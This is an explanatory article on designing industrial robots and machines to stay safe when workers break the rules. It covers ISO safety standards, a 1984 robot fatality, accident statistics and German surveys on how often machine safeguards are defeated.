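# Designing robots and other physical AI systems that stay safe when people break the rules for using them

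## How robot safety rules assume people will behave

Robots, automated machines and self-driving cars can move with enough force to injure people, so their designers have to decide in advance what people nearby are likely to do. Factory robots are a good place to start because engineering committees have written detailed safety standards for them, with explicit assumptions about human behaviour.

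Many factory robots are jointed arms that work inside a robot cell, which consists of the arm, the equipment around it and the safeguards that keep people away while it moves. In one such cell, an arm might feed metal castings into a milling machine. A fence with one gate surrounds the arm. The gate has an interlock, a device that stops the arm when someone opens the gate and keeps it stopped while the gate is open. After the gate is closed, the arm restarts only when someone presses a button outside the fence. A worker passes castings in through an opening in the fence that has a light curtain across it, a row of light beams that signals the arm to stop when a hand breaks one of them.

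This cell is safe if people enter by the gate instead of climbing the fence, and if nobody shuts the gate and presses start while a colleague is still inside. It also relies on technicians following lockout/tagout, which means locking the machine in a safe state and tagging the lock before they work on it. Finally, it assumes that nobody defeats the safeguard by taping a magnet over the gate switch so that the arm keeps running with the gate open.

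Expectations like these make up the protocol, the written or unwritten rules of interaction that a machine's design assumes people will follow. A protocol violation is any departure from these rules, whether or not anyone is to blame. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses "violation" more narrowly, for deliberate departures only, and calls unintended ones errors.

### Kinds of violation

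People can break a safety rule because they slip up, react by reflex, take a shortcut, don't know the rule or intend to break it. A measure that prevents one kind of violation often does nothing to prevent another.

In a slip or lapse, a worker fails to do what they intended, for example by pressing start on the wrong panel or forgetting to hang the lock. HSE points out that these errors are common in familiar work that skilled people can do without concentrating, and that training cannot eliminate them. Better design can make them rarer or less harmful, for instance by putting the start button where the person pressing it can see the whole inside of the cell.

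Instructions are even less effective against reflexes. When a casting slides out of the gripper and a worker grabs for it, the worker has no time to think about a warning sign. The designer has to protect the worker physically, with more distance, a slower arm, or a sensor that stops the arm in time.

People who take shortcuts know the rule and break it to get the work done. For example, a technician might reach into a machine to clear a jam because that takes ten seconds and the full shutdown takes ten minutes. According to HSE, people who take shortcuts are rarely malicious, and they often do it where the equipment or the task is badly designed. Making the shutdown quicker may prevent more shortcuts than another reprimand would.

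People can also act out of ignorance, believing the wrong action is right. Training is the proper remedy, but a visitor who wanders in has had none. HSE adds that people often mistake the errors of badly trained workers for deliberate rule-breaking. This confusion matters when a court has to decide who was at fault for an injury.

A deliberate act here means one that serves some purpose other than the work, such as sabotage or a prank. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, excludes sabotage from human error and leaves it to disciplinary measures. The automation company Omron reasons similarly in a worked example about a robot that shares space with an operator. Someone tampers with the sensor that detects whether a workpiece is in place. Because the tampering saves no time and skips no step, Omron attributes it to curiosity or a prank and concludes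 that it is not a critical design consideration. This test is workable, but it treats saving effort as the main thing that makes misbehaviour predictable, when people also play with machines out of boredom.

### Remove the hazard, guard it, then warn

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the general method for designing safe machines in *Safety of machinery* (2010), usually known as ISO 12100. The designer first sets the limits of the machine, which include foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The designer then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each (the probability of harm combined with its severity) and judges whether that risk needs reducing. ISO tells designers to assume that any hazard left without protective measures will eventually hurt someone.

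Reducing the risk then follows a fixed order, the three-step method:

1. Inherently safe design removes the hazard or shrinks it. In the milling cell, the designer could move the greasing points outside the fence so that nobody has to go in, run the arm more slowly, or leave enough room between the arm and the fence that it cannot crush anyone.
2. Safeguards deal with what remains. These are the fence, the interlocked gate and the light curtain.
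3. Information for users covers the rest, through warning signs, the manual, advice on training and protective equipment.

According to the European Commission's guide to the EU's Machinery Directive, a manufacturer must do all it can to make a machine safe through its design before relying on guards, and all it can with guards before relying on warnings.

Rules come last because they work only if people follow them. A sign helps only if somebody reads it, remembers it and acts on it at the right moment, whereas a slow arm stays slow no matter who is near it or what they are thinking about. ISO notes that information for use reduces risk only when the user acts on it. A draft revision of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), states more directly that experience shows people may not follow instructions, and that even well-designed safeguards can fail or be defeated. The draft would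 require designers to account for training and protective equipment being less reliable than proven technical measures.

Evidence from outside robotics supports this ranking. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a Campbell systematic review, analysed 100 studies covering 120 safety interventions. Engineering controls reduced accidents more than other approaches, particularly when they did not depend on workers deciding to use them. Only about a third of the studies were high quality and many were low quality, so the review is better evidence for the ranking than for any precise estimate of accident reduction in a robot cell.

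Rules are still useful because some risks survive every technical measure, and training remains the best remedy when people simply don't know better. Safeguards also depend on how people behave, since a gate switch protects nobody once someone has taped it shut. In its 2025 draft, ISO asks designers to estimate how strong the incentive to defeat a safeguard will be. The incentive grows when the safeguard slows production, is awkward to use, or prevents a task that somebody has to do.

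### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

No designer can plan for everything people might do. The dividing line in ISO 12100 is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means using a machine in a way the designer did not intend but "which can result from readily predictable human behaviour". The same standard contains examples of such behaviour, which the European Commission repeats in its guide:

- an operator losing control of the machine;
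- reflexes when something malfunctions or goes wrong;
- lack of concentration or carelessness;
- taking the line of least resistance in a task;
- pressure to keep the machine running in all circumstances;
- the behaviour of certain people, such as children.

Predictable misuse includes carelessness and taking the easiest route, which people usually do on purpose. The Commission says misuse can be predictable whether or not it is intentional. In one of its examples, a driver leaves the cab door of an earthmoving truck open in hot weather, which defeats the air filtering and noise control. In another, two people operate a press built for one. The definition is largely meant to cover ordinary behavior like this.

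The three-step order also applies to any misuse the designer has foreseen. The Commission expects the designer to prevent the misuse by technical means as far as possible, and to use warnings for the risk that remains. For example, a device can stop a mobile machine from travelling when the driver is away from the controls.

The Commission points designers to past use of similar machines, accident investigations and general knowledge of human behaviour as guides to what is predictable. ISO cautions them against assuming that a lack of accidents means a low risk. This still leaves a lot to judgement, especially when deciding whether behaviour is "readily" predictable. For example, a person can climb a fence, but whether that is readily predictable depends on how far away the gate is, how high the fence is, and what the person wants on the other side.

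The October 2025 draft would exclude illegal misuse, and anything not readily predictable, from the risk assessment. This seems to conflict with the draft's own instruction to consider why people defeat safeguards, because disabling a guard may itself break workplace safety law. The wording is not final. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German listing for a newer draft, gives 14 September 2026 as the deadline for public comments, and the 2010 edition remains in force meanwhile. EU law defines foreseeable misuse separately, and courts deciding injury claims apply legal tests that may differ from ISO's.

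### The 2025 robot standard

Industrial robots have a more specific standard, ISO 10218, which takes precedence over ISO 12100 where the two differ. ISO published a thorough revision in February 2025. The standard has two parts because one company typically makes the arm and another turns it into a working installation.

Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* standard is for the manufacturer and treats the robot arm as an incomplete machine. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), is for the integrator, the company that combines robots, tools, guards and control software. An arm with a gripper is a "robot system". Adding workpieces, the program and supporting machinery makes it a "robot application". A "robot cell" is the application together with its safeguards and protected space.

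The two parts also split the job of foreseeing misuse. Part 1 covers misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, and Part 2 covers misuse that the integrator can. A manufacturer can expect somebody to lean into the arm's path, but it can't know whether the arm will be carrying a hot metal bolt or a box of paper tissues (ISO's examples). Only the integrator can take that into account.

One small change takes into account people's habit of misusing the emergency stop. *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by Matthias Umbreit, who is active in ISO's robotics committee, describes a new requirement for a "normal stop", for use at the end of a shift, for example. The requirement is partly meant to reduce that misuse.

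The change that drew the most attention concerns robots that share space with people. ISO had covered these in a separate 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and has now moved most of its requirements into Part 2. It also dropped the term "collaborative robot". ISO holds that only an application can be collaborative, because the danger depends on the tool, the workpiece and the layout as much as on the arm. An application is collaborative if the robot and an operator are inside the same safeguarded space during at least one task. John Jakomin, chief engineer of the robot company Slip Robotics, told Manufacturing Dive that the change was an "overdue correction". The change means that a factory that buys a "cobot" can't assume people can work safely beside it until someone has assessed the risks of the particular job.

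People and robots can share a space in four ways, which EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, describes in its guidance:

- Under monitored standstill, the robot stops when a person enters and the control system checks that it stays still until the person has left.
- Under hand-guided control, the operator steers the robot with a handheld device, and the robot stops when the operator lets go.
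- Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors to measure the distance to a person and slows or stops the robot before the gap falls below a calculated separation distance.
- Power and force limiting allows contact, but keeps the robot slow and light enough that a blow or a squeeze stays below set limits of force and pressure.

ISO now treats monitored standstill as a general safety function and lists only the other three as features of collaborative applications. Power and force limiting tolerates slips and reflexes best, because the design already allows for a collision. Umbreit gives the example of a person who involuntarily reaches into the robot's work area. EU-OSHA notes that robots limited in this way lift less, reach less far and move more slowly than traditional ones.

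ISO wrote ISO 10218 for workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the operators are working adults. The standard doesn't cover consumer products or service robots that the public can reach. It also leaves out children, whose behaviour ISO 12100 lists as foreseeable. If a robot arm covered by ISO 10218 is moved to a shop with the same gripper, that detailed standard no longer applies, but the general duty under ISO 12100 to consider the public and children still does.

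### Who is responsible for what

Four parties are responsible for a robot cell. The designer, normally the arm's manufacturer, is responsible for the arm's strength, speed, controls and built-in safety functions. The integrator is responsible for the fence, gate, tool and layout, which account for most of what tempts people to take shortcuts.

ISO's list of measures for the employer, who runs the robot cell, includes safe working procedures, supervision, permits, training and any extra safeguards. ISO 12100 leaves all of these outside its scope and does not rank them. In the United States, an industry standard partly fills this gap. According to The Robot Report, the American adoption of ISO 10218 gained a third part in October 2025, covering user requirements that the ISO documents leave out. The law firm Orr & Reno's *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots* summarizes guidance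 from the US workplace safety agency, which also makes the employer responsible for ensuring that the integrator has put a safe system in place, so hiring an integrator does not transfer the whole duty.

"User" here means the person at the machine. (ISO uses the term for whoever is responsible for operating the installation, usually the employer.) Users are expected to follow the procedures and leave the safeguards alone, but they rarely choose the layout or the production target. This is one reason HSE tells investigators to find out why a person failed instead of stopping at "operator error".

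One company can hold several of these roles, and can take on a new one without noticing. Under the 2025 draft of ISO 12100, a user who makes safety-relevant modifications to a machine can count as one of its designers. If the owner of the milling cell cuts a second opening in the fence to speed up loading, the owner takes on a designer's work for that opening, including predicting who will reach through it.

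## A trained operator killed inside a robot's work area in 1984, and the accident record since

On 21 July 1984, an industrial robot at an American die-casting plant trapped a 34-year-old operator, who died in hospital five days later. A month after the accident, a team from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research agency, visited the plant and interviewed his colleagues. The operator had broken a rule he had learned only three weeks earlier, and NIOSH staff later gave two different explanations for his death.

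### The accident

The plant had about 280 employees and had automated two of its 24 die-casting machines, which force molten metal into moulds. According to NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the robot took each casting out of the machine, dipped it in a tank to cool it and put it in a press that trimmed off excess metal. The cycle had 27 steps and took about a minute.

*Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins, 1990) reports that the company had bought the robot second-hand and designed the safeguards itself, without the manufacturer's help. Today the company would be called its own integrator. It put up a railing of two horizontal pipes, the upper one at waist height, with an interlocked gate. The railing left gaps of 32 inches (81 cm) between the gate and the die-casting machine and 19 inches (48 cm) beside the trim press. A steel "safety pole", 4 inches (10 cm) thick, stood inside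 the railing and was meant to keep the arm from swinging into the aisle if the controls failed.

The operator had 15 years' experience of die casting, and managers and colleagues considered him very capable with the robot. He had nicknamed it "Robby". On 1 July he finished the manufacturer's one-week course, where the instructors warned operators never to enter the robot's work area while it was running. Colleagues had seen him do it anyway and had warned him.

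At about 1 p.m. he went in again. He may have climbed over or through the railing, or walked through one of the gaps. His reason is also uncertain, but he had an air hose, and several colleagues thought he was trying to clear scrap metal off the floor. As the robot turned, its back end pinned him against the pole. The robot stalled, but its drive kept pushing against his chest.

The man at the next machine couldn't see the operator, and heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Colleagues tried and failed to move the robot with its teach pendant, a handheld controller for programming. The director of manufacturing freed the operator with a pendant from another robot, about 30 minutes after the first robot had trapped him. There were no outward signs of crushing, and X-rays showed no damage to bones or internal organs. This suggests that the long pressure on his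 chest did more harm than the first contact, but the family refused an autopsy, so the full extent of his injuries is unknown.

### His behaviour or the layout?

NIOSH concluded in its summary that the major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim". Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, reached the same judgement, reasoning that the operator had been trained and had ignored repeated warnings.

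Four years later, Etherton and Collins described this death together with a second one and emphasized instead that both work areas had openings that let a worker enter without stopping the robot. Collins co-wrote both articles, and the facts of the 1984 case had not changed.

The pole is another problem for the first explanation. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledged that neither the operator nor management had noticed the pinch point, the space between the pole and the back of the robot where a person could get trapped. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert to employers that December, adds that the operator apparently assumed the area was safe because it was outside the arm's working zone. He knew he was breaking a rule, but he probably didn't know how dangerous that spot was.

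We can compare the explanations by asking which change would have kept him alive. The robot would have stopped if he had opened the gate, but a course, instruction on the job and warnings from colleagues had all failed to get him to use it. A fourth reminder would probably have failed too. Stricter supervision had a better chance, because he had gone in before and a supervisor could have stopped him then. But someone would have had to be watching his workstation, which his nearest colleague couldn't see.

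Closing the gaps in the railing would have kept the operator out if he walked through one of them. If he climbed over the railing, a higher fence would have made entry harder. The company put up a six-foot chain-link fence afterwards. NIOSH's first report describes unauthorised entry as now "impossible", but Sanderson and colleagues changed this to "more difficult". The weaker wording is right, because in one of four earlier Japanese deaths they reviewed, a repairman had climbed over a safety fence. A light curtain or a pressure-sensitive floor could have covered both routes, since it detects a person however they got in.

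Removing the pole, which the company also did, would have eliminated this particular trap. But the operator would still have been within reach of a moving robot, and people in the aisle would have needed other protection from a runaway arm.

The last possible safeguard is a robot that backs away when it hits something. Sanderson and colleagues suggested software for this and noted that one American manufacturer had already developed such a system. The operator had no visible crushing injuries, so such a system might well have saved him even after everything else had gone wrong.

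The behavioural explanation is correct but incomplete, and it gives a designer little to work with. The operator broke the rule, and anyone who knew he had broken it before could have predicted he would do so again. Each of the physical changes would have reduced the danger without anyone having to persuade him to follow the rule.

Sanderson and colleagues reported a trend at the time towards less guarding in some European countries, to avoid a false sense of security and teach workers self-discipline. The second death in Etherton and Collins's article is evidence against relying on self-discipline. The victim, a 51-year-old at a car-parts plant, had worked with his robot for nine years and had helped to install it. Ten months before his death, he entered its work area while it was running, and the arm struck him on the back of the head and knocked him down. His employer told him again to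 stop the robot before entering, and added a folding gate with an interlock.

However, the interlock covered only half of the gate, and two other openings had no protection. On 11 October 1986 he went in again, and nobody knows why. The arm knocked him onto a conveyor and pressed on his chest until he suffocated. He had gone back in even though the same machine had already hit him on the head, which suggests that self-discipline is a weak safeguard. Etherton and Collins still asked for more discipline as well as better fences.

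### What NIOSH recommended

The December 1984 alert contained recommendations on design, training and supervision. On design, NIOSH told companies to:

- install physical barriers with interlocked gates;
- back up the interlocks with motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors;
- put barriers between the robot and fixed objects such as posts, so that nobody can get into a pinch point;
- leave enough clearance around all the moving parts, since a robot often needs more room than the worker it replaces;
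- provide remote diagnostic instruments so that workers can trace most faults from outside, and post a second person who can switch the robot off whenever someone has to work within its reach;
- light the work and control areas well;
- mark the robot's zones of movement on the floor.

The training advice was to teach programmers, operators and maintenance workers about the specific robot they would work with, including its full range of motion and emergency stops, and to give experienced staff refresher courses. Operators should never be within reach of a running robot. Anyone programming or maintaining one should run it slowly and look out for pinch points. Supervisors should let nobody into its work area until the robot is on hold, powered down or at reduced speed, and should watch experienced workers closely because they can become complacent.

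The second item on the design list matters most for this case, because the plant had no working presence sensors. The list has no measure for dealing with the scrap metal. A tray to catch it, or a scheduled stop for sweeping, might have removed the operator's reason for entering the work area. Removing that reason would have been the first step in ISO's three-step method.

### Deaths and injuries since

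Sanderson and colleagues called the 1984 case the first publicly documented robot death in the United States. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) dates the first such death to 1979, when a robot arm that retrieved parts struck a worker at a car plant.

Layne, a NIOSH researcher, also produced the main national count. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles a census of fatal work injuries from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government records. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its short descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then checked the results by hand. Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 involving stationary robots and 7 involving mobile ones. In 32 of the 41 deaths, the robot hit the person while moving under its own power.

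At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. The descriptions specify the kind of maintenance in 17 of these cases, and in 12 it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Such jobs are often quick, and people are tempted to take shortcuts on them. Twenty-nine of the deaths happened at employers with more than 100 staff, although Sanderson and colleagues had expected trouble at small firms that fit used robots into old production lines. This may only be because larger employers were more able to afford robots.

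A mobile robot can depend on the same kind of rule as a fenced one, as a death in 2015 shows. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, describe a driverless forklift at a water-bottling warehouse in Washington State. When its sensors detected an obstruction, it sounded an alarm and stopped, then restarted automatically once the obstruction was gone. The manufacturer instructed users to press the emergency stop before clearing anything away. Investigators believe that a worker crouched under the forks, out of the sensor's view, and pulled off a piece of plastic without pressing the stop. The vehicle restarted and the forks came down on him. The cell in the previous section restarted only when someone deliberately pressed a button, and the same design might have saved his life.

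The best-known US figures on non-fatal robot accidents come from reports that employers send to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015–2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The 23 with mobile robots caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures to the legs and feet. Based on the tasks and causes in the reports, Sanders and colleagues concluded that stationary robots need guards, and sensors that can detect individual hands and fingers, which a system built to notice a whole person may miss.

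The 77 injuries were counted from reports that cover only amputations, the loss of an eye and hospital admissions. According to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, these reports come from only 32 of 54 states and territories, because the other 22 run their own enforcement.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers a larger set of cases, 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. In 191 of them the robot caught or crushed someone, and another 134 were collisions. About 46% happened while the robot was in operation, 43% during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The operators hurt during production were typically doing something unusual, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. A Swedish series of 36 accidents from decades earlier, which Sanderson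 and colleagues cite, had a similar split, with 14 in normal operation and 15 during repair, programming or setup.

Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including 148 to "access to dangerous places or parts", and the other 132 to unsafe conditions. They traced the unsafe behaviour to causes such as heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines. They also compared the accidents with three risk assessments from Korean electronics companies, which together listed 70 hazards. None of the assessments considered the operators' psychology or job stress.

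The comparison is more convincing than the split between unsafe behaviour and unsafe conditions. The 1984 death would presumably count as unsafe behaviour, although the gaps in the railing were also an unsafe condition. Lee and colleagues class correcting an error without a complete stop as an unsafe condition, but it could just as well be unsafe behaviour. The figure of 237 measures how often investigators could point to something a person did, not how often better design would have made no difference. Lee and colleagues also state that 80% of accidents repeat in similar ways. They don't explain how they got this number, but if it is even roughly right, most of these accidents were foreseeable from earlier ones.

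The newest large count comes from *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the state's insurance claims for robot-related terms, and three reviewers read each of the 2,399 results and kept 1,076. About 85% of these were minor claims, with at most a week off work. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and the researchers suggest that better safety standards may have helped. But they had no reliable employee counts to calculate rates, so fewer workers or a change in reporting could also explain part of the fall.

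In the Ohio data, overexertion accounts for 21% of the claims and slips, trips and falls for 11%, so many "robot-related" injuries did not involve a robot hitting anyone. Suresh and colleagues class 76% of the claims as collaborative, but their category includes applications such as welding and material handling from 2001 onwards. The 76% figure therefore doesn't mean that modern robots built for contact with people caused three-quarters of the injuries.

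There is no comparable update for deaths. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace*, its current overview, still gives the figure of 41 for 1992–2017.

### How many were inside a guarded area?

No national count directly shows how many of the people hurt or killed by robots were inside a safeguarded area. Both operators whose deaths Etherton and Collins described were inside one with the robot running. Layne found a robot cell, cage or curtain mentioned in 10 of the 41 US deaths. At least that many involved one, since a short description can easily leave out the fence. In Ohio, 150 claims involved a caged robot, 336 involved an uncaged one, and the other 590 didn't contain enough information to tell. The 148 Korean cases of access to dangerous places come closest to a direct count, but some of those places may have had no fence.

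Where the records give a reason for entry, the person usually went in to fix something. Sanderson and colleagues noticed that the victims in the 1984 case and the four Japanese deaths had entered to deal with a problem themselves. One of the Japanese workers had climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. Layne's cases involving jams and dirty sensors fit the same pattern. For a designer, this means that the people most likely to be inside the fence are skilled workers with a job to do, and a stronger fence alone does not get that job done.

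### What accident reports leave out

All of these totals are too low. Layne's search would have missed any description that used a word like "manipulator" instead of "robot". The Ohio data exclude the self-employed and most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves. Workers may also leave injuries unreported because they fear retaliation or can't afford time off. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) cites estimates that administrative databases miss up to 70% of occupational injuries of all kinds. Deaths are harder to overlook, so Layne's figure is probably closer to the truth than the injury counts.

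The descriptions also lack detail, and they have changed over time. Maintenance appears in 42% of Layne's cases from 1992–2004 and 73% of those from 2005–2017. It may have become more dangerous relative to other work, but the census also gave its staff more space for descriptions in later years. Retelling can introduce errors too. Layne's one-sentence summary of the 1984 accident describes the robot's arm striking the operator, but the original investigators found that the robot's back end had pinned him.

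The biggest gap in the accident record is the number of times people enter a robot's work area and come out unharmed. Suppose two factories each have one death inside a running robot cell, but workers had entered the cell 100 times in the first factory and 100,000 times in the second. The accident reports would look the same, although the risk per entry differs by a factor of a thousand. Reports show how many injured people had broken a rule, but measuring the danger of breaking it also requires knowing how often people do so, and nobody files a report when a worker clears a jam and walks out again. The Swedish data include a ratio of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, but this counts robots rather than entries.

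This gap affects design decisions. If entries are rare and often fatal, the priority is to keep people out. If workers enter every day and are seldom hurt, they have learned from experience that they can ignore the rule, and a designer should make the machine safe for someone already inside. The 1984 operator's earlier entries suggest the second case, but his colleagues mentioned them only because he died.

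Sensors could supply some of the missing numbers. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a system that tracked operators' positions in two working factory cells. The operators spent most of their time in a small region and seldom entered large parts of the safety zone. Traffic around the two cells differed noticeably, even though the cells were similar. In one cell, the researchers used the data to shrink the protective field by about 17% and measured a 9% rise in productivity. Such data can show how often people enter an area, but low traffic alone is a poor reason to protect it less, since people probably seldom stood in the space between the robot and the pole in 1984.

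## Surveys of how often machine safeguards are defeated

Accident reports don't record the times when people defeat a safeguard and nobody is injured. Germany's statutory accident insurers, whose umbrella body is now called DGUV, compensate injured workers and inspect workplaces. They tried to fill this gap with two surveys of people who see a lot of machines, one published in 2006 and one carried out between 2020 and 2022.

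### The 2006 study

For *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) collected 940 questionnaires about metalworking companies, mostly at the insurers' training centres. On average, respondents estimated that people had defeated just under 37% of safeguards, permanently or temporarily. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) splits this into 14% permanently and 23% temporarily.

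The study's summary describes the respondents as about a thousand safety experts, but only about 65% were inspectors or safety specialists. The rest were other training-course participants from the shop floor or management. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate, just under a third. They know their machines best, but they also have a reason to judge them favorably.

In the questionnaire, 43% of the answers on why people defeat safeguards were about time: 22% were about working faster, 14% about time or performance pressure, and 7% about higher output. Not knowing or underestimating the danger came up about half as often as saving time. Respondents most often linked defeating safeguards with clearing faults, followed by setting up the machine.

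In the second part of the study, inspectors filled in a longer questionnaire whenever they found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit or someone pointed one out. The resulting 202 cases show how safeguards are defeated. They can't show how often, because the questionnaire covered only defeated safeguards, and a taped switch is easier to spot than a change in software.

Defeating a safeguard took 12 minutes on average, and in about three-quarters of cases people needed no specially made or purchased tool or key. Most of the machines were less than ten years old. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the workers how to do it. Where people had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or set-up, 30–40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the work without defeating it. In more than two-thirds of the cases where people defeated a safeguard for a particular task,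 they left it defeated when the machine went back to automatic running.

Inspectors rated the danger of defeating safeguards at 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6, while operators rated it at 2.53. DGUV attributes the difference to experience, because people conclude after a thousand uneventful days that nothing ever happens. The study treats the inspectors' rating as roughly correct. It probably is for the severity of an accident, but neither group knows the risk per entry, because inspectors hear about the accidents and operators see the uneventful days.

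### The 2020–2022 follow-up

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey covering all industries. DGUV's institute for occupational safety advertised the five-minute questionnaire at trade fairs, in journals and on social media, and 839 people answered, most of them safety professionals. Respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%.

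Respondents again named clearing faults most often as the task (63.3%), followed by set-up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). Movable guards, such as interlocked gates, were the type of safeguard reported as defeated most often. 45.4% of respondents said people defeat them frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for protective devices such as light curtains. DGUV says this is because protective devices get in the way less.

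About half of the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case where a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. In companies where managers tolerated the practice, an estimated 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, against 22.9% elsewhere. DGUV also reports a rate of accidents caused by defeated safeguards, which was 36.8% in companies that tolerated the practice and 17.9% in the others. However, respondents were asked only whether such an accident had ever happened, so these figures are presumably the shares of respondents who knew of at least one.

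EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, adds an estimate that defeating safeguards causes about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. DGUV's survey report doesn't contain this number, and none of its 16 questions was about the number of injuries.

### What the estimates are worth

The percentages from both surveys are averages of what respondents believed, not counts of defeated safeguards, and the answers to the second survey varied widely. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes the aim of the first study as a "rough estimate". Yet DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) treats the 37% as proven, and DGUV's *A new app* (2018) extends "around a third" from metalworking to stationary machinery in general.

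The estimates could be too high or too low. People who attend safety courses or answer a survey about defeating safeguards are probably more alert to the problem than most, which would push the estimates up. But workers can quickly undo about 90% of the tricks they use, so an inspector may find everything in order and underestimate how often safeguards are defeated.

The drop from 37% to 27.2% doesn't show that safeguards were defeated less often, because the first figure is a share of safeguards in metalworking and the second is a share of machines in all industries. If someone tapes over one of a machine's four safeguards, only a quarter of its safeguards are defeated, but the whole machine counts as defeated. The closest comparison with the 37% is the 39.6% for wood and metal machines, which suggests little change. However, most respondents (57.3%) thought that defeating had declined over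 the previous decade.

The injury figures are even less reliable. Respondents to the first survey blamed defeated safeguards for almost a quarter of all work accidents. Insurers had recorded 676,690 non-fatal machine accidents for 1996–2000, and a quarter of those would be more than 30,000 a year, over three times the later estimate. Accidents may have become rarer in between, but the gap is too wide to support an estimate much more precise than "thousands a year".

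The link between tolerance and accidents is plausible, but the survey can't show that tolerance causes accidents. Small companies are more tolerant of defeating safeguards and also do it more, so company size could explain part of the pattern. An outside adviser to fifty companies is also more likely than someone at a single plant to have come across both a tolerant manager and an accident.

Despite these uncertainties, it is clear that people often defeat safeguards, mostly to get a job done. The same jobs appear in both surveys, which is consistent with the deaths during unjamming and troubleshooting in the American records. A designer can use these findings without knowing whether the true figure is 20% or 40%.

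### The incentive matrix

DGUV's institute turned the findings into a method for predicting which safeguards people will want to defeat. DGUV sets it out as a table, the incentive matrix, which someone familiar with operating the machine helps to fill in for one safeguard at a time:

1. List every task in the machine's life, including set-up, fault clearing, cleaning and repair, with the operating mode for each.
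2. Check whether that mode permits the task. If it doesn't, the incentive is "high".
3. Check whether the task is possible without defeating the safeguard. If it isn't, the incentive is again "high".
4. Otherwise, imagine that the safeguard is gone and ask what the worker would gain, such as speed or a better view. Score each benefit 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (clear).
5. If every score is 0, the incentive is "low". A single + is enough to make it "present".
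6. Give the safeguard the worst result from any task.

The last step rules out averaging across tasks because nine harmless tasks don't offset one that leads a worker to defeat a safeguard. As in the 2006 cases, a worker who tapes over a switch to clear a jam may leave the tape on for the rest of the year.

In the milling cell from the first section, a casting has jammed halfway into the milling machine's clamp with the robot's gripper still holding it. The worker has to ease the arm backwards while watching the gripper. The safeguard is the gate switch. The table compares three versions of the cell, with illustrative scores, assuming that the available mode permits the task in each.

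| Question | Arm moves only in automatic mode, gate shut | Worker can also move the arm from a panel outside the fence | Worker can move the arm slowly from inside with a handheld control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible without defeating the switch? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gain in speed | not scored | ++ | 0 |
| Gain in view | not scored | ++ | 0 |
| Gain in effort | not scored | + | 0 |
| Incentive to defeat | High | Present | Low |

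In the first version, the worker has no legitimate way to free the casting. The second version provides one, but the worker has to go in to look, come out, shut the gate, move the arm a little and go back in. With the switch taped over, a colleague could move the arm while the worker stood beside it and watched.

The third version has a manual mode that limits the arm to a low speed, no more than 250 millimetres per second under ISO 10218. The worker selects this mode, opens the gate and carries the control inside. The arm moves only while the worker holds down a button, and letting go stops the dangerous movement at once, according to DGUV's *Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*. The worker can now stand where the view is good and free the casting in one visit, so taping over the switch would gain nothing.

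The zeros depend on details, however. If switching modes takes five minutes, defeating the safeguard saves time again. Some faults appear only at production speed, so finding them needs its own row in the matrix, and perhaps a window or a camera.

DGUV considers a machine with a "high" incentive unsafe and says it should not carry the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU requirements. About half of the machines in the 2006 cases carried the mark. A rating of "present" means that somebody needs to look into the problem, since the matrix can't predict whether a particular worker in a particular company will act on the incentive.

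### ISO 14119 and a Canadian test

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, includes the same procedure. According to the sensor maker SICK, the 2013 edition added the evaluation of people's motivation to defeat interlocks. The current edition dates from September 2024.

ISO defines defeating an interlock as a reasonably foreseeable action that disables or bypasses it "either manually or by using readily available objects". These objects include coins, adhesive tape, string, wire, screwdrivers and spare actuators (the part on the gate that operates the switch). Under this definition, a designer has to treat a taped-on magnet as foreseeable.

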